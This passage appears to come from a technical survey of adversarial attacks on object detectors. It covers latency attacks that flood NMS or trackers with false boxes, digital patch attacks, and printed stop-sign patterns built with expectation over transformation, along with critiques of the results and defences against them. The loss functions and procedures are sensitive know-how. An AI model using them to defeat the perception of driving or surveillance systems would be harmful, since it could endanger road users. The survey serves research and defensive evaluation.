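f₃ = mean over boxes i of [ (c_i − 1)² + (w_i h_i / (W H))² ].

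Here c_i, w_i and h_i are a box's confidence, width and height, and W and H are the image's width and height. The mean covers only boxes of the classes under attack. In a 416 by 416 image, a box of 208 by 208 pixels with a confidence of 0.3 contributes 0.49 + 0.0625. Halving its sides cuts the second term to 0.004, so further shrinking hardly lowers the loss. f₃ has no term that moves boxes apart, but YOLOv3's grid already spreads their centres across the image.

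Daedalus has no fixed perturbation budget. It uses gradient descent to minimize

‖δ‖ + c · f₃(x + δ),

where δ is the perturbation and c sets the weight of the attack against the distortion. It writes each pixel of the new image as ½(tanh ω + 1) and optimizes ω, so every value stays between 0 and 1 without clipping. A run succeeds if f₃ falls by a chosen share γ of its value on the clean image. After a success the attack lowers c to look for a smaller perturbation, and after a failure it raises c, for up to five rounds.

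A test on ten COCO images favoured the third loss.

| Loss | Seconds per image | Success at γ = 0.5 | Success at γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and pairwise IoU | 2,376 | 40% | 20% |
| Confidence, size and distance | 1,549 | 100% | 40% |
| Confidence and size | 1,337 | 100% | 70% |

The rows can be compared on running time but not strictly on success rate, because γ measures the fall in a different loss in each row. Even the fastest version takes 22 minutes per image on one GPU. Untargeted TOG took about a second on YOLOv3, though on other hardware.

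YOLOv3 returned 812 boxes on 100 clean COCO images and 286,469 on the perturbed versions. The latter is about 2,865 per image, or 27% of all its candidates. *Daedalus* measures success mainly by the false positive rate, the share of returned boxes that are wrong. This rate was at least 90% even at γ = 0.1 and reached 99.9% in the strongest attacks. The mAP fell from 45–59%, depending on the thresholds, to 0–17.8%. These ranges come from only ten images for each value of γ.

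*Daedalus* calls the perturbations imperceptible, which is doubtful for the strong attacks. The average distortion rose from 97 at γ = 0.3 to 1,835 at γ = 0.7 and 14,391 at γ = 0.9. The unit is unclear, since the last two figures exceed 721, the largest Euclidean length a perturbation of a 416 by 416 image can have when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Two changes to NMS failed to stop the attack. Soft-NMS lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. Boxes that don't overlap keep their scores, and the false positive rate reached 100%. The other change discarded every box smaller than about 4,170 square pixels, or 65 by 65. It barely altered the false positive rate or the mAP, so many of the false boxes must have been larger than that. This rule would also discard small real objects.

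### Phantom Sponges: false boxes that cost time

YOLO's network does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, but the work of NMS depends on how many candidates pass the confidence threshold. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, exploit this to delay the detector. They use PGD with a limit on Euclidean length to compute one universal perturbation, and the loss has three parts:

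L = λ₁ · L_count + λ₂ · L_area + λ₃ · L_keep.

- L_count adds up how far each rejected candidate falls short of the confidence threshold, and divides the total by the number of candidates.
- L_area is the average area of the boxes that pass the threshold.
- L_keep is one minus the best IoU between an object reported in the clean image and any box reported in the perturbed one, averaged over the objects.

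With a threshold of 0.25, a candidate with a confidence of 0.10 adds 0.15 to the sum in L_count, and it adds nothing once its confidence reaches 0.25. Daedalus would keep pushing the confidence towards 1, but to cause a delay, the candidate only has to enter NMS. The delay attack raises the confidence for a single class, "car", because the simplest form of NMS compares only boxes of the same class.

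Shapira and colleagues trained the pattern on 1,500 driving photographs and tested it on 500 others, using the small version of YOLOv5 on a Quadro T1000 GPU. They set λ₃ to 1 − λ₁, so λ₁ = 1 gives no weight to keeping the original detections.

| Image | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time (ms) | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 2.2 | 100% |
| Pattern with λ₁ = 0.6, length 30 | 9,000 | 13 | 77% |
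| Pattern with λ₁ = 1, length 70 | 19,200 | 37.1 | 18% |

Random patterns of the same strength did not slow NMS. On 15 video clips, the stronger pattern raised the total time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. It also hid most of the objects. Shapira and colleagues say that the attack can go unnoticed because the original objects stay detected, but this applies only to the weaker pattern, which lengthened processing by 45%.

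Preserving detections also depends on the kind of image. In driving photographs, objects tend to appear in the same areas, so the pattern can create false boxes elsewhere. On PASCAL VOC, whose photographs are more varied, the weaker pattern produced only 3,000 candidates and an NMS time of 5.4 milliseconds.

The comparisons made in successive rounds add up to at most the N(N − 1)/2 given above, so the worst-case running time is quadratic in the number of candidates, not factorial as Shapira and colleagues state. *Can't Slow me Down* models NMS time as constant up to some number of boxes and quadratic beyond it. Going from 80 to 19,200 candidates raises the maximum number of comparisons from 3,160 to 184 million, a factor of about 58,000, but the measured NMS time rose only by a factor of 17. This is because a GPU makes many comparisons at once, and false boxes that overlap are removed early.

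### The same flood on different devices

Later attacks produced similar numbers of candidates on other hardware. *Overload* (2023) tested its attack on a Jetson NX, a small embedded computer. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for a more recent attack, Groundswell. All three rows below are for the small version of YOLOv5.

| Attack | Device | Candidates entering NMS | Clean (ms per image) | Attacked (ms per image) |
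|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges | Quadro T1000 | about 19,200 | 24.7 | 62.2 |
| Groundswell | desktop GPU | about 19,000 | 15.2 | 41.4 |
| Overload | Jetson NX | over 20,000 for most images | 16.4 | about 213 |

The flood added 26 milliseconds on the desktop GPU, 38 on the Quadro and nearly 200 on the Jetson, so a delay measured on one device is a poor guide to the delay on another. *Can't Slow me Down* also found that the bottleneck depends on the device. Embedded GPUs have too few cores for the IoU calculations, whereas desktop GPUs spend most of the extra time moving data between the GPU and the processor. Groundswell, like Phantom Sponges, has a trade-off between adding delay and preserving the original detections. Its strongest setting kept 18% of them, and a setting that kept 64% took only 24.0 milliseconds.

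Monteuuis and colleagues (2025) retested four published attacks, including Daedalus, Overload and Phantom Sponges, on 15 YOLO models. According to Gu and colleagues, none of the attacks carried over to other YOLO versions or model sizes, and the universal patterns failed on new datasets. Shapira and colleagues had already found that their pattern trained on YOLOv5 left YOLOv3 with 10 candidate boxes and YOLOv4 with 5, so it hid objects from those versions and caused no delay. A pattern trained on all three versions slowed them all, with NMS times between 17 and 23 milliseconds.

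The retest also covered seven hardware platforms, but it timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes instead of running every attack on every device. It concluded that when NMS runs on a GPU, an attack cannot produce enough candidates to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a CPU, attacks could make NMS take up to two seconds for YOLOv5, but less than half a second for YOLOv8. YOLOv8 doesn't use anchors, so it has a third as many candidates as YOLOv5 and needs at most a ninth as many comparisons.

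Whether such delays matter depends on the time allowed per frame. A camera at 30 frames per second allows 33 milliseconds, and the stronger Phantom Sponges pattern exceeds that limit but would stay within one of 100 milliseconds. Overload's 213 milliseconds on the Jetson appears to contradict the retest, perhaps because the two tests used different implementations of NMS.

### Caps and hardened detectors

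Limiting the number of boxes is the obvious defence, but it saves time only if the limit applies before NMS. Ultralytics' software passes at most 30,000 boxes to NMS and reports at most 300 afterwards. YOLOv5 never reaches the first limit because it produces only about 25,000 boxes. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the second limit to 10, which cut the number of boxes reported under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. As Gu and colleagues point out, this does not show that NMS ran any faster, since it had already processed every candidate.

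Keeping only the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates would limit duplicate removal to 499,500 comparisons. The number of real objects lost should depend on the attack. Phantom Sponges raises the confidence of false boxes only as far as the threshold, so confident real detections should still rank above them. Daedalus pushes the confidence of false boxes towards 1, so they could displace real ones. *Can't Slow me Down* adds that a suitable limit is hard to choose for crowded scenes, where a low limit rejects real objects and a high limit admits false boxes.

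*Can't Slow me Down* instead trains detectors on adversarial examples made by raising the objectness loss. This loss is a good substitute for the attack's own loss because perturbations computed from the two produced similar detector outputs. Their cosine similarity was between 0.875 and 0.95, compared with at most 0.2 for the classification loss. The training gives extra weight to the background, where false objects appear first. On a Jetson Orin NX, it raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. The method leaves NMS unchanged, so it works only as long as the trained detector keeps the number of false candidates low.

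### Detectors without NMS

Nguyen and colleagues note that transformer detectors such as DETR do not rely on NMS. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 do not rely on it either in their usual form. An attacker can still make these detectors report false objects, and no longer needs to keep the false boxes small or far apart, because no later step deletes overlapping ones. However, extra boxes do not slow the detector itself.

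They can slow the software that uses its output. In video, a tracker links each new detection to an object from earlier frames, usually by scoring every pair of detection and tracked object. False detections add pairs, and those that become tracked objects add more in later frames. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attack this step behind YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, a fast transformer detector. For the two YOLO models, they use PGD to raise

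Σ σ(50 · (c_i − 0.25)) + 0.1 · (spread of the box centres),

where c_i is the confidence of box i and 0.25 is the detection threshold. The first term approximates the number of reported boxes. A box at 0.24 counts as 0.38 and one at 0.26 as 0.62, so the count has a usable gradient near the threshold. The second term favours boxes far apart, which are more likely to become separate tracked objects. RT-DETR outputs only 300 boxes and proved harder to flood this way, so its version of the loss pushes each of them past the threshold individually.

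Gu and colleagues trained a universal perturbation for each detector and measured running times on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal. The table shows how many times longer detection and tracking together took with each of two common trackers.

| Detector | ByteTrack, ε = 8/255 | ByteTrack, ε = 32/255 | OC-SORT, ε = 8/255 | OC-SORT, ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
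| YOLOv10-n | 1.47 | 6.90 | 2.11 | 13.54 |
| YOLO26-n | 1.18 | 3.10 | 1.37 | 5.09 |
| RT-DETR-l | 1.09 | 1.90 | 1.11 | 2.19 |

No run in the table exceeded the 33-millisecond limit at the usual budget of 8/255, but YOLOv10 with OC-SORT exceeded it on every frame at four times that budget. The ranking of the detectors can change with the perturbation, since RT-DETR with ByteTrack slowed by a factor of 1.22 under a different perturbation at 8/255. Many of the false objects were chairs, umbrellas and other things that a driving system could filter out before tracking.

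Delays in tracking vary between set-ups as much as delays in NMS do. SlowTrack, an earlier attack on trackers that use the output of detectors with NMS, made tracking 454 times slower in its developers' tests. Gu and colleagues' survey cites a later measurement on a Jetson AGX Orin in which tracking time rose about 43-fold, from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds.

Capping the number of boxes passed from the detector to the tracker limits the delay but also discards real detections. Admitting only ten boxes per frame from RT-DETR reduced the slowdown at a perturbation of 8/255 from 1.08 to 1.01 times, but on clean video it discarded 58% of the detections. At that perturbation size, the cap does more harm than the delay it prevents, so it would be worth using only against attacks that flood the tracker with many more boxes.

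## Perturbations confined to a patch

TOG, DAG and Daedalus make small changes all over the image. A patch attack changes only one small region, but it can give the pixels there any value. Since the patch is visible, the attacker focuses on how small it can be and where it can go, which both matter if the patch will be printed.

### A mask in place of a budget

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, write the patched image as

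x′ = x ∘ (1 − m) + z ∘ m.

The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, z holds the patch's pixels, and ∘ multiplies two images value by value. The attacker follows the gradient of a detection loss with respect to z and clips z to the valid range of pixel values after each step. Pixel values have no other limit, so the remaining constraints are the patch's size and position.

The linear score from the first section gives a rough idea of how a patch's size affects its strength. An attack on a whole 416 by 416 image can change 519,168 values by up to 8 levels each, a total of 4.2 million levels. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, and each can move about 128 levels from mid-grey, for a total of 3.8 million. If every pixel had the same weight, the two attacks could shift a score by about the same amount. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels has a total of only 0.15 million levels, about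 1/27 of the whole-image total. Position also matters, because pixels far from an object usually have less weight.

### DPatch

Patch attacks on detectors were adapted from attacks on classifiers. A conspicuous patch can outweigh everything else in a picture when a classifier gives only one answer, but a detector can report the patch and all the other objects too. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *AdvDetPatch*, pasted a classifier patch meant to look like a toaster into a photograph, and Faster R-CNN still labelled the real objects correctly.

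Their own attack, which they later renamed DPatch, tries to make the detector report the patch instead of the real objects:

1. Fix the detector's weights and fill a region of 20 by 20 pixels in the top left corner with random values.
2. Replace the true boxes and labels with a box at the patch and a class of the attacker's choice, such as "tv".
3. Compute the detector's training loss for this false list, including the class and box terms.
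4. Change the patch's pixels to lower the loss, and repeat with other images.

The result is one patch for all images. With the patch in the corner of an image, the regions that YOLO and Faster R-CNN picked out as likely objects clustered around it instead of spreading across the image.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on PASCAL VOC 2007. An untargeted patch, one with no chosen class, cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone from 75.10% to 2.90%. For YOLO they report a drop from 65.70% to 0.00%, although Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, quote the result as 3.4%.

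The effect of targeted patches varied widely with the target class. On Faster R-CNN, a "cow" patch reduced mean average precision to 0.38% and a "tv" patch to 0.98%, but a "bike" patch reduced it only to about 25% and a "boat" patch to 33.50%. False bike detections can lower only the average precision for bikes, but under the "bike" patch the other 19 classes also fell, to between 8.7% and 41.1%, so the detector must have been missing or mislabelling real objects.

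Nguyen and colleagues say DPatch needs 1,000 to 20,000 training iterations, but Liu and colleagues report that their "tv" patch kept improving until about 200,000. A test that allows only ten iterations is therefore weak evidence of how a fully trained patch would perform.

### Valid pixel values and a different loss

Lee and Kolter found that DPatch never clips the patch to the valid range, a serious flaw because a patch with values below 0 or above 1 can't be saved or printed as an image. Liu and colleagues' published algorithm does lack a clipping step. Without clipping, each pixel can change by any amount, so the limit calculated above on what a small patch can do no longer applies.

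Lee and Kolter also changed the loss. Instead of moving the output towards a false list, they raise the training loss for the true objects y:

z ← clip( z + α · sign(∇_z J(x′, y)) ).

TOG's untargeted attack, published a year later, perturbs the whole image to raise the same loss. Liu and colleagues' formula for an untargeted DPatch also raises this loss, but their algorithm sets a target label and lowers the loss. Lee and Kolter compared their method with the version in the algorithm.

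They attacked YOLOv3 on COCO with 416 by 416 pixel images and trained for up to 300,000 iterations. The table gives the mAP in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for three confidence thresholds.

| Patch | Confidence 0.001 | Confidence 0.1 | Confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, unclipped | 9.21 | 7.23 | 4.88 |
| Lee and Kolter, unclipped | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
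| DPatch, clipped | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, clipped | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

The unclipped and clipped rows differ in more than clipping. The unclipped patches measured 120 by 120 pixels and stayed in the top left corner. The clipped patches appeared anywhere in the image, at sizes from 80 by 80 to 120 by 120 pixels, with random rotation and brightness, which made the task harder. Some of DPatch's loss of strength may therefore come from the movement.

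Lee and Kolter summarize their result as a drop in mAP from 55.4% to single digits, but those two figures come from different confidence thresholds. The mAP fell from 55.4% to 13.8% at a threshold of 0.001, and from 40.9% to 7.2% at 0.5. A randomly placed patch also covers some objects. Lee and Kolter call the clipped DPatch only marginally better than a random image, which suggests that almost any image of that size would cause a good part of DPatch's 16-point drop in mAP.

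They blame DPatch's weakness on its loss. The centre of the patch lies in a single cell of YOLO's grid, so one box dominates the loss. Once the detector reports the patch, the loss is low even if the detector still reports everything else. In their tests, the detector often did report both. Their own loss counts every true object and grows most when the detector misses them all.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the list contains only the patch, a box on a real object counts as background, and an objectness of 0.95 adds −log 0.05 = 3.0 to the loss. TOG's vanishing attack relies on this term. However, if the code averages the background loss over all 10,647 candidates, each real object would add only about 0.0003, and the term would have little effect.

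Lee and Kolter's loss does not depend on YOLO's grid. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) uses it against four versions of Faster R-CNN.

### How a patch hides an object it does not touch

A patch in the corner can affect the detection of a car in the middle of the image because of the detector's receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a given output. Each layer with filters larger than 1 by 1 widens this area. If a filter covers 3 by 3 grid positions that lie 32 pixels apart, its output depends on 64 more pixels of image width than each of its inputs does. Six such layers add 384 pixels, nearly the full width of a 416-pixel image.

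A large receptive field makes the influence possible, but the detector also has to use what lies around an object. Training encourages this because surroundings are informative. For example, an aeroplane usually has sky or a runway near it.

A low mAP alone does not show that a patch exploits this, because the patch could also lower mAP by attracting false detections. To rule that out, Saha and colleagues placed a 100 by 100 pixel patch in the top left corner, used only images in which no object of the target class touched it, and ignored false detections at the patch. Their attack lowered only the target class's probability at the true objects and left YOLOv2's objectness alone.

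With a separate adversarial patch for each image, YOLOv2's mAP on PASCAL VOC fell from 76.04% to 55.42%. It was 76.33% with a white patch and 76.20% with random noise, so covering the corner did not by itself lower mAP. Because the confidence threshold was only 0.005, weakened detections still counted. More of them would probably have disappeared at an ordinary threshold.

Average precision fell by 35 points for trains and 34 for aeroplanes, but by only 5 for dining tables. Detection of trains and aeroplanes may depend more on their surroundings, or these objects may be large enough to reach closer to the corner.

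One patch per class, trained on half the images and tested on the other half, did about as well. Saha and colleagues then tested whether versions of the detector that depend less on an object's surroundings would resist the attack, computing new patches for each version.

| Version of YOLOv2 | Clean mAP (%) | With patch (%) | Share of clean mAP lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.85 | 56.24 | 27% |
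| Trained to rely less on features outside each box | 76.09 | 64.84 | 15% |
| Trained on objects pasted into other scenes | 65.67 | 60.35 | 8% |
| 1 by 1 filters in the later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0% |

Shrinking the receptive field made the detector immune to the corner patch but lowered its score on clean images by 17 points. The version trained on pasted objects is better evidence that the detector learns to rely on context. Its receptive field was still large, but the surroundings in its training images were less informative, and the patch did much less damage.

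*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that in any nonlinear model trained end to end, something outside an object must affect the output for that object. The paper uses this claim to justify a patch that stays harmless until someone puts, say, a traffic cone nearby. The proof wrongly assumes that nonlinearity forces pixels to interact. A model that squares each pixel value and adds up the results is nonlinear, but no pixel changes the effect of another. Even if the claim were true, it would only guarantee influence from somewhere outside the object, and the version of YOLOv2 with 1 by 1 filters shows that a corner can have no effect on the output for an object.

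### Do two-stage detectors see a smaller area?

Wu, Dai and Xia (2020), in *DPAttack*, claim that Faster R-CNN resists local changes better than YOLOv4 because its features have smaller receptive fields. They draw thin lines across each detected object, in a grid or an "asteroid" shape, and lower every class score that exceeds a threshold. An attack succeeds if the detector no longer reports any box. The table gives their results with grids on 500 by 500 pixel COCO images.

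| Lines in each direction | YOLOv4 success | Pixels changed | Faster R-CNN success | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.45% | 15.3% | 0.55% |
| 2 | 100% | 0.87% | 61.5% | 1.10% |
| 3 | 100% | 1.29% | 86.5% | 1.47% |
| 4 | 100% | 1.54% | 84.6% | 1.63% |

Faster R-CNN was clearly harder to attack in this test, but the explanation does not follow. Wu, Dai and Xia inferred the size of each receptive field from the spacing of the feature grid, which they give as 4 pixels for Faster R-CNN and 32 for YOLOv4, without measuring it. The spacing does not determine how much of the image affects each feature. Features 4 pixels apart can have very large receptive fields if enough layers come before them.

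The two step sizes are also poorly matched. The original Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 has a step of 16 pixels, so the 4 is probably the step of the finest of several grids in a later version. YOLOv4, like YOLOv3, has grids with steps of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and the 32 in the comparison is from the coarsest.

Their second reason is that region of interest pooling lets all features in a proposal contribute equally. But in the original design, pooling keeps only the largest value in each cell, so one strong feature from a patch can displace its neighbours. The patch still reaches only some of the 49 cells directly, which may limit its effect a little.

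Other results do not show the same gap. Liu and colleagues' untargeted patch reduced both detectors to about 5% of their clean mAP or less. Nguyen and colleagues repeat the receptive-field claim in their survey, but in their ten-iteration test, DPAttack cut mAP by 20% on Faster R-CNN and 23% on YOLOv3. DPatch did slightly more damage to Faster R-CNN. Wu, Dai and Xia's result may be specific to the two models they tested, or to a measure that counts an attack as a failure if a single box survives.

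### Size, position and distance

In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial patches of different sizes and positions on YOLOv3. To correct for objects that the patch covers, they compared the number of objects detected with the adversarial patch to the number detected with a white patch in the same place. If YOLOv3 detects eight objects with the white patch and two with the adversarial one, the success rate for that image is 75%.

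The success rate stayed below 50% for patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels. It passed 90% at 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.8% of the image, and larger patches raised it only slightly. This part of the study used only eight test images, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the need for a fairly large patch is consistent with the rough calculation at the start of this section.

DPatch seems to contradict the claim that patch size matters. Its "cow" patches of 20, 40 and 80 pixels a side left Faster R-CNN with 0.38%, 0.36% and 0.29% mAP. The difference in detectors could explain this, but DPatch's lack of a clipping step is the likelier reason.

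DPAttack does clip its pixels, and it removed every box from YOLOv4's output by changing less than 1% of the image. Its two advantages over Pavlitskaya and colleagues' patches are that it computes new pixel values for each image and that it draws its lines on the objects, where the gradients of its loss were larger than outside the boxes.

Position matters even for a patch that covers no object. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a patch at the centre of the image, where it succeeded 95% of the time. When they moved it by as little as one pixel, success fell to about 18%, probably because the pattern no longer lined up with the detector's grid, whose cells are at least 8 pixels wide. Training at random positions raised success to 72.1%, and also varying the position within each batch of training images raised it to 73.5%. That last gain of 1.4 points is smaller than the variation between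 runs with different random seeds, which reached 3.75 points.

Liu and colleagues concluded that position makes no difference, because Faster R-CNN's mAP was 25.14% with fixed-position patches and 25.51% with randomly positioned ones. This appears to compare two ways of training, and it does not show the effect of moving a patch trained for one position.

Fewer figures are available on the effect of distance. On driving photographs, Saha and colleagues' patch in the top left corner, well above most of the traffic, cut average precision from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for pedestrians, so the detector kept more than half of its precision on both. Lee and Kolter observed that a printed patch had less influence on objects farther away and failed against the most confident detections, but they give no measurements.

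All these experiments used YOLOv4 or older detectors. The 2026 patch results on YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 in earlier sections do not isolate the effect on objects the patch does not touch.

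## Printed perturbations seen by a camera

Most of the patches in the previous section were fed to the detector as digital files, so their pixels were exactly as the attack had computed them. When a pattern is printed and then seen by a camera, the printer, the lighting, and the camera's distance and angle all change its pixels. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any pattern could still fool a detector after these changes.

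### Stop signs that detectors still found

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) perturbed 100 cropped photographs of stop signs to make YOLO miss the signs. Their attacks were the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, and L-BFGS, an optimizer that searches for a small perturbation. They then printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints. The table shows how often YOLO found the stop sign.

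| Print | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative version | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, the iterative attack cut detection by more than half. At 1.5 metres it made no difference, and Lu and colleagues concluded that the camera could no longer resolve the fine pattern. But the test is weak at that distance because YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs, which left few detections for an attack to remove.

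A pattern can work better from further away. Perturbations computed on a sign classifier were coarser, and the fast gradient sign version of these reduced YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Each pattern seems to work within a range of distances, and a car approaching a sign passes through many.

Evtimov and colleagues printed stop signs that fooled classifiers from several distances and angles, some with a poster over the whole sign and others with a few stickers. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Evtimov's images and videos of these signs. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones, but Lu and colleagues judged this by watching the videos and gave no detection rates.

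Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons for the difference. The classifiers had received each sign cropped from its frame and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which makes near and distant signs look much alike. The pattern therefore never had to work at different scales, and cropping also removed much of the effect of the viewing angle. A detector receives the whole frame, including the sign's surroundings.

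A detector also places its boxes inexactly. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box of the right size counts as correct even if it is shifted sideways by up to a third of its width. That is 10 inches for a sign 30 inches wide, so the pattern has to fool the detector from many positions within the box. Lu and colleagues did not test these reasons separately. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fools a detector, not that such a pattern was impossible.

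### Signs built from video

Two months later, some of the same researchers presented one. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each video. They used 12 of the videos to compute a pattern, five to decide when to stop and five to test the result. Their method projects one pattern T onto the sign in every frame, matching the sign's position, angle and brightness, and lowers

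Φ(T) = (1/N) · Σ_i max_b φ_i(b),

where N is the number of frames and φ_i(b) is the stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gives to box b in frame i. This is the maximum loss from the second section, averaged over frames.

Tiny changes could hide a sign in a single image, but a pattern that worked across all the frames had to be plainly visible. Lu and colleagues made three such patterns and stuck prints of them onto a real sign. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN still detected a stop sign.

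| Pattern | Projected digitally | Printed | Ordinary sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty on visible change | 1 of 110 frames | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Penalty on visible change | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Same penalty, far more steps | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked digitally, but in print only the most extreme one, which came from running the attack for far more steps, made a sign clearly harder to detect than an ordinary one. The comparison probably understates the effect of all three, because the ordinary sign was 20 inches wide and the altered ones were 30, and smaller signs are harder to detect.

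Even the extreme pattern did not reliably hide the sign. Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 13 of 77 frames with trees behind it, but in 65 of 132 with sky behind it, including 48 of the 51 taken from close up. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that poor contrast with the trees may have helped hide it. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) later objected that the sign was hard even for a person to see against the trees.

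Strong patterns are more likely than small perturbations to keep working when an image loses resolution. When Lu and colleagues halved the resolution of an image and enlarged it again, Faster R-CNN recovered the sign in all ten images with small perturbations. The same treatment did not help against the printed extreme pattern, where the detector found the sign in 72 of 209 frames, compared with 78 before. A distant camera also removes fine detail, so a pattern that depends on it is likely to fail in the same way.

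### Averaging over views, and two penalties for print

Averaging the loss over many views is the central idea of expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues had developed for classifiers. In general terms, the attacker looks for the pattern z that minimizes

E_{x,t} [ L( M_t(x, z) ) ],

where x is a random background, t is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of size, and M_t places the transformed pattern in the background. L is any of the detection losses from earlier sections. In practice, the attacker replaces the expectation E with an average over a random sample. Lu and colleagues' loss does much the same, with filmed views in place of simulated ones.

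EOT is meant to prevent a pattern from working in only one view. Suppose one pattern reduces a sign's score to 0.05 in one view but leaves it at 0.90 in two others, while a second reduces it to 0.40 in all three. The averages are 0.62 and 0.40, so EOT favours the second, which hides the sign in all three views at a detection threshold of 0.5. But averaging can also favour a pattern that occasionally fails. Scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 average 0.33, which is lower than the second pattern's 0.40, even though the detector still finds the sign in one view.

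Printers cause a different loss, because they cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. The printability penalty, which Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, take from earlier work on face recognition, adds up how far each pixel p of the pattern P lies from the nearest colour in a set C of printable ones:

L_nps = Σ_{p∈P} min_{c∈C} |p − c|.

A pixel with a value of 200 adds 20 to the penalty if the nearest printable greys are 180 and 230. The penalty steers the attack away from colours that would change in print. A printer may also reproduce a printable colour inaccurately, as Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) mention in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, and the penalty doesn't cover this.

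The smoothness penalty, or total variation, is meant to prevent the loss of fine detail. In Thys and colleagues' version, it compares each pixel with the next one in its row and the next one in its column:

L_tv = Σ_{i,j} √( (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² ).

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a 100 by 100 pixel checkerboard of single black and white pixels has a total variation of about 14,000. A patch of the same size with one black half and one white half has a total variation of 100. From far enough away, a camera blends the checkerboard into an even grey but still distinguishes the two halves of the other patch.

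Eykholt and colleagues use a similar formula for total variation, with absolute differences. Their original method instead limited the overall size of the perturbation, which produced pixelated patterns that failed as the camera moved away. They report that replacing that limit with total variation increased the attack's range, but they give no figures.

### Printed stop signs for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2

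ShapeShifter, Chen and colleagues' attack on Faster R-CNN, combines EOT with a loss averaged over all the proposals in an image. The RPN's filtering of proposals has no useful gradient, so at each step the attack treats the surviving proposals as fixed. The attack changes only the red part of the stop sign so that people can still read the white lettering.

Chen and colleagues printed one pattern meant to make the detector report a person, one meant to make it report a sports ball, and one with no target label. They photographed each indoors at 15 combinations of angle and distance, with distances from 5 to 40 feet. With a confidence threshold of 30%, Faster R-CNN failed to report a stop sign as its top detection in 93% of the photographs for each of the first two patterns and 73% for the untargeted one. The intended label was the top detection in 87% of the photographs for "person" but only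 40% for "sports ball", because the detector often reported a cake instead.

Fainter versions did much worse, and the faint "person" pattern hid the stop sign in only 13% of photographs. All the patterns failed at 60 degrees, the steepest angle tested. EOT protects a pattern only against the transformations in its sample, and Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to having left that kind of distortion out of the simulated views.

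They then filmed the stronger patterns from a car driving through a parking lot at 5 to 15 miles per hour, with a real stop sign beside each one. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame.

| Pattern | Frames | Seen as a stop sign | Seen only as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

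These are the strongest printed results of the period, and the real sign in the same frames rules out bad light or blur as the cause. But consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so each row is closer to one trial than to 400. The untargeted pattern also failed in 4 of the 15 indoor photographs, including one taken straight on from 25 feet, so a single successful drive does not show that it works in general. The patterns did not carry over well to other models either. A Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone still found a stop sign in at least 13 of the 15 indoor photographs of each pattern.

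Eykholt and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 with a poster that covers the whole stop sign and with two rectangular stickers. Their first patterns failed when the sign moved from its original place in the image, much as Pavlitskaya and colleagues' patch failed when it moved by a pixel. They therefore varied the sign's position and rotation at random during the attack. Their loss is the highest stop-sign probability in the image, averaged over views, plus the two print penalties.

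They started filming each sign from 30 feet away and stopped when it left the picture. They also ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos, without computing a new pattern for that detector. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector did not report a stop sign.

| Detector and place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, laboratory | 85.6% | 85.0% |
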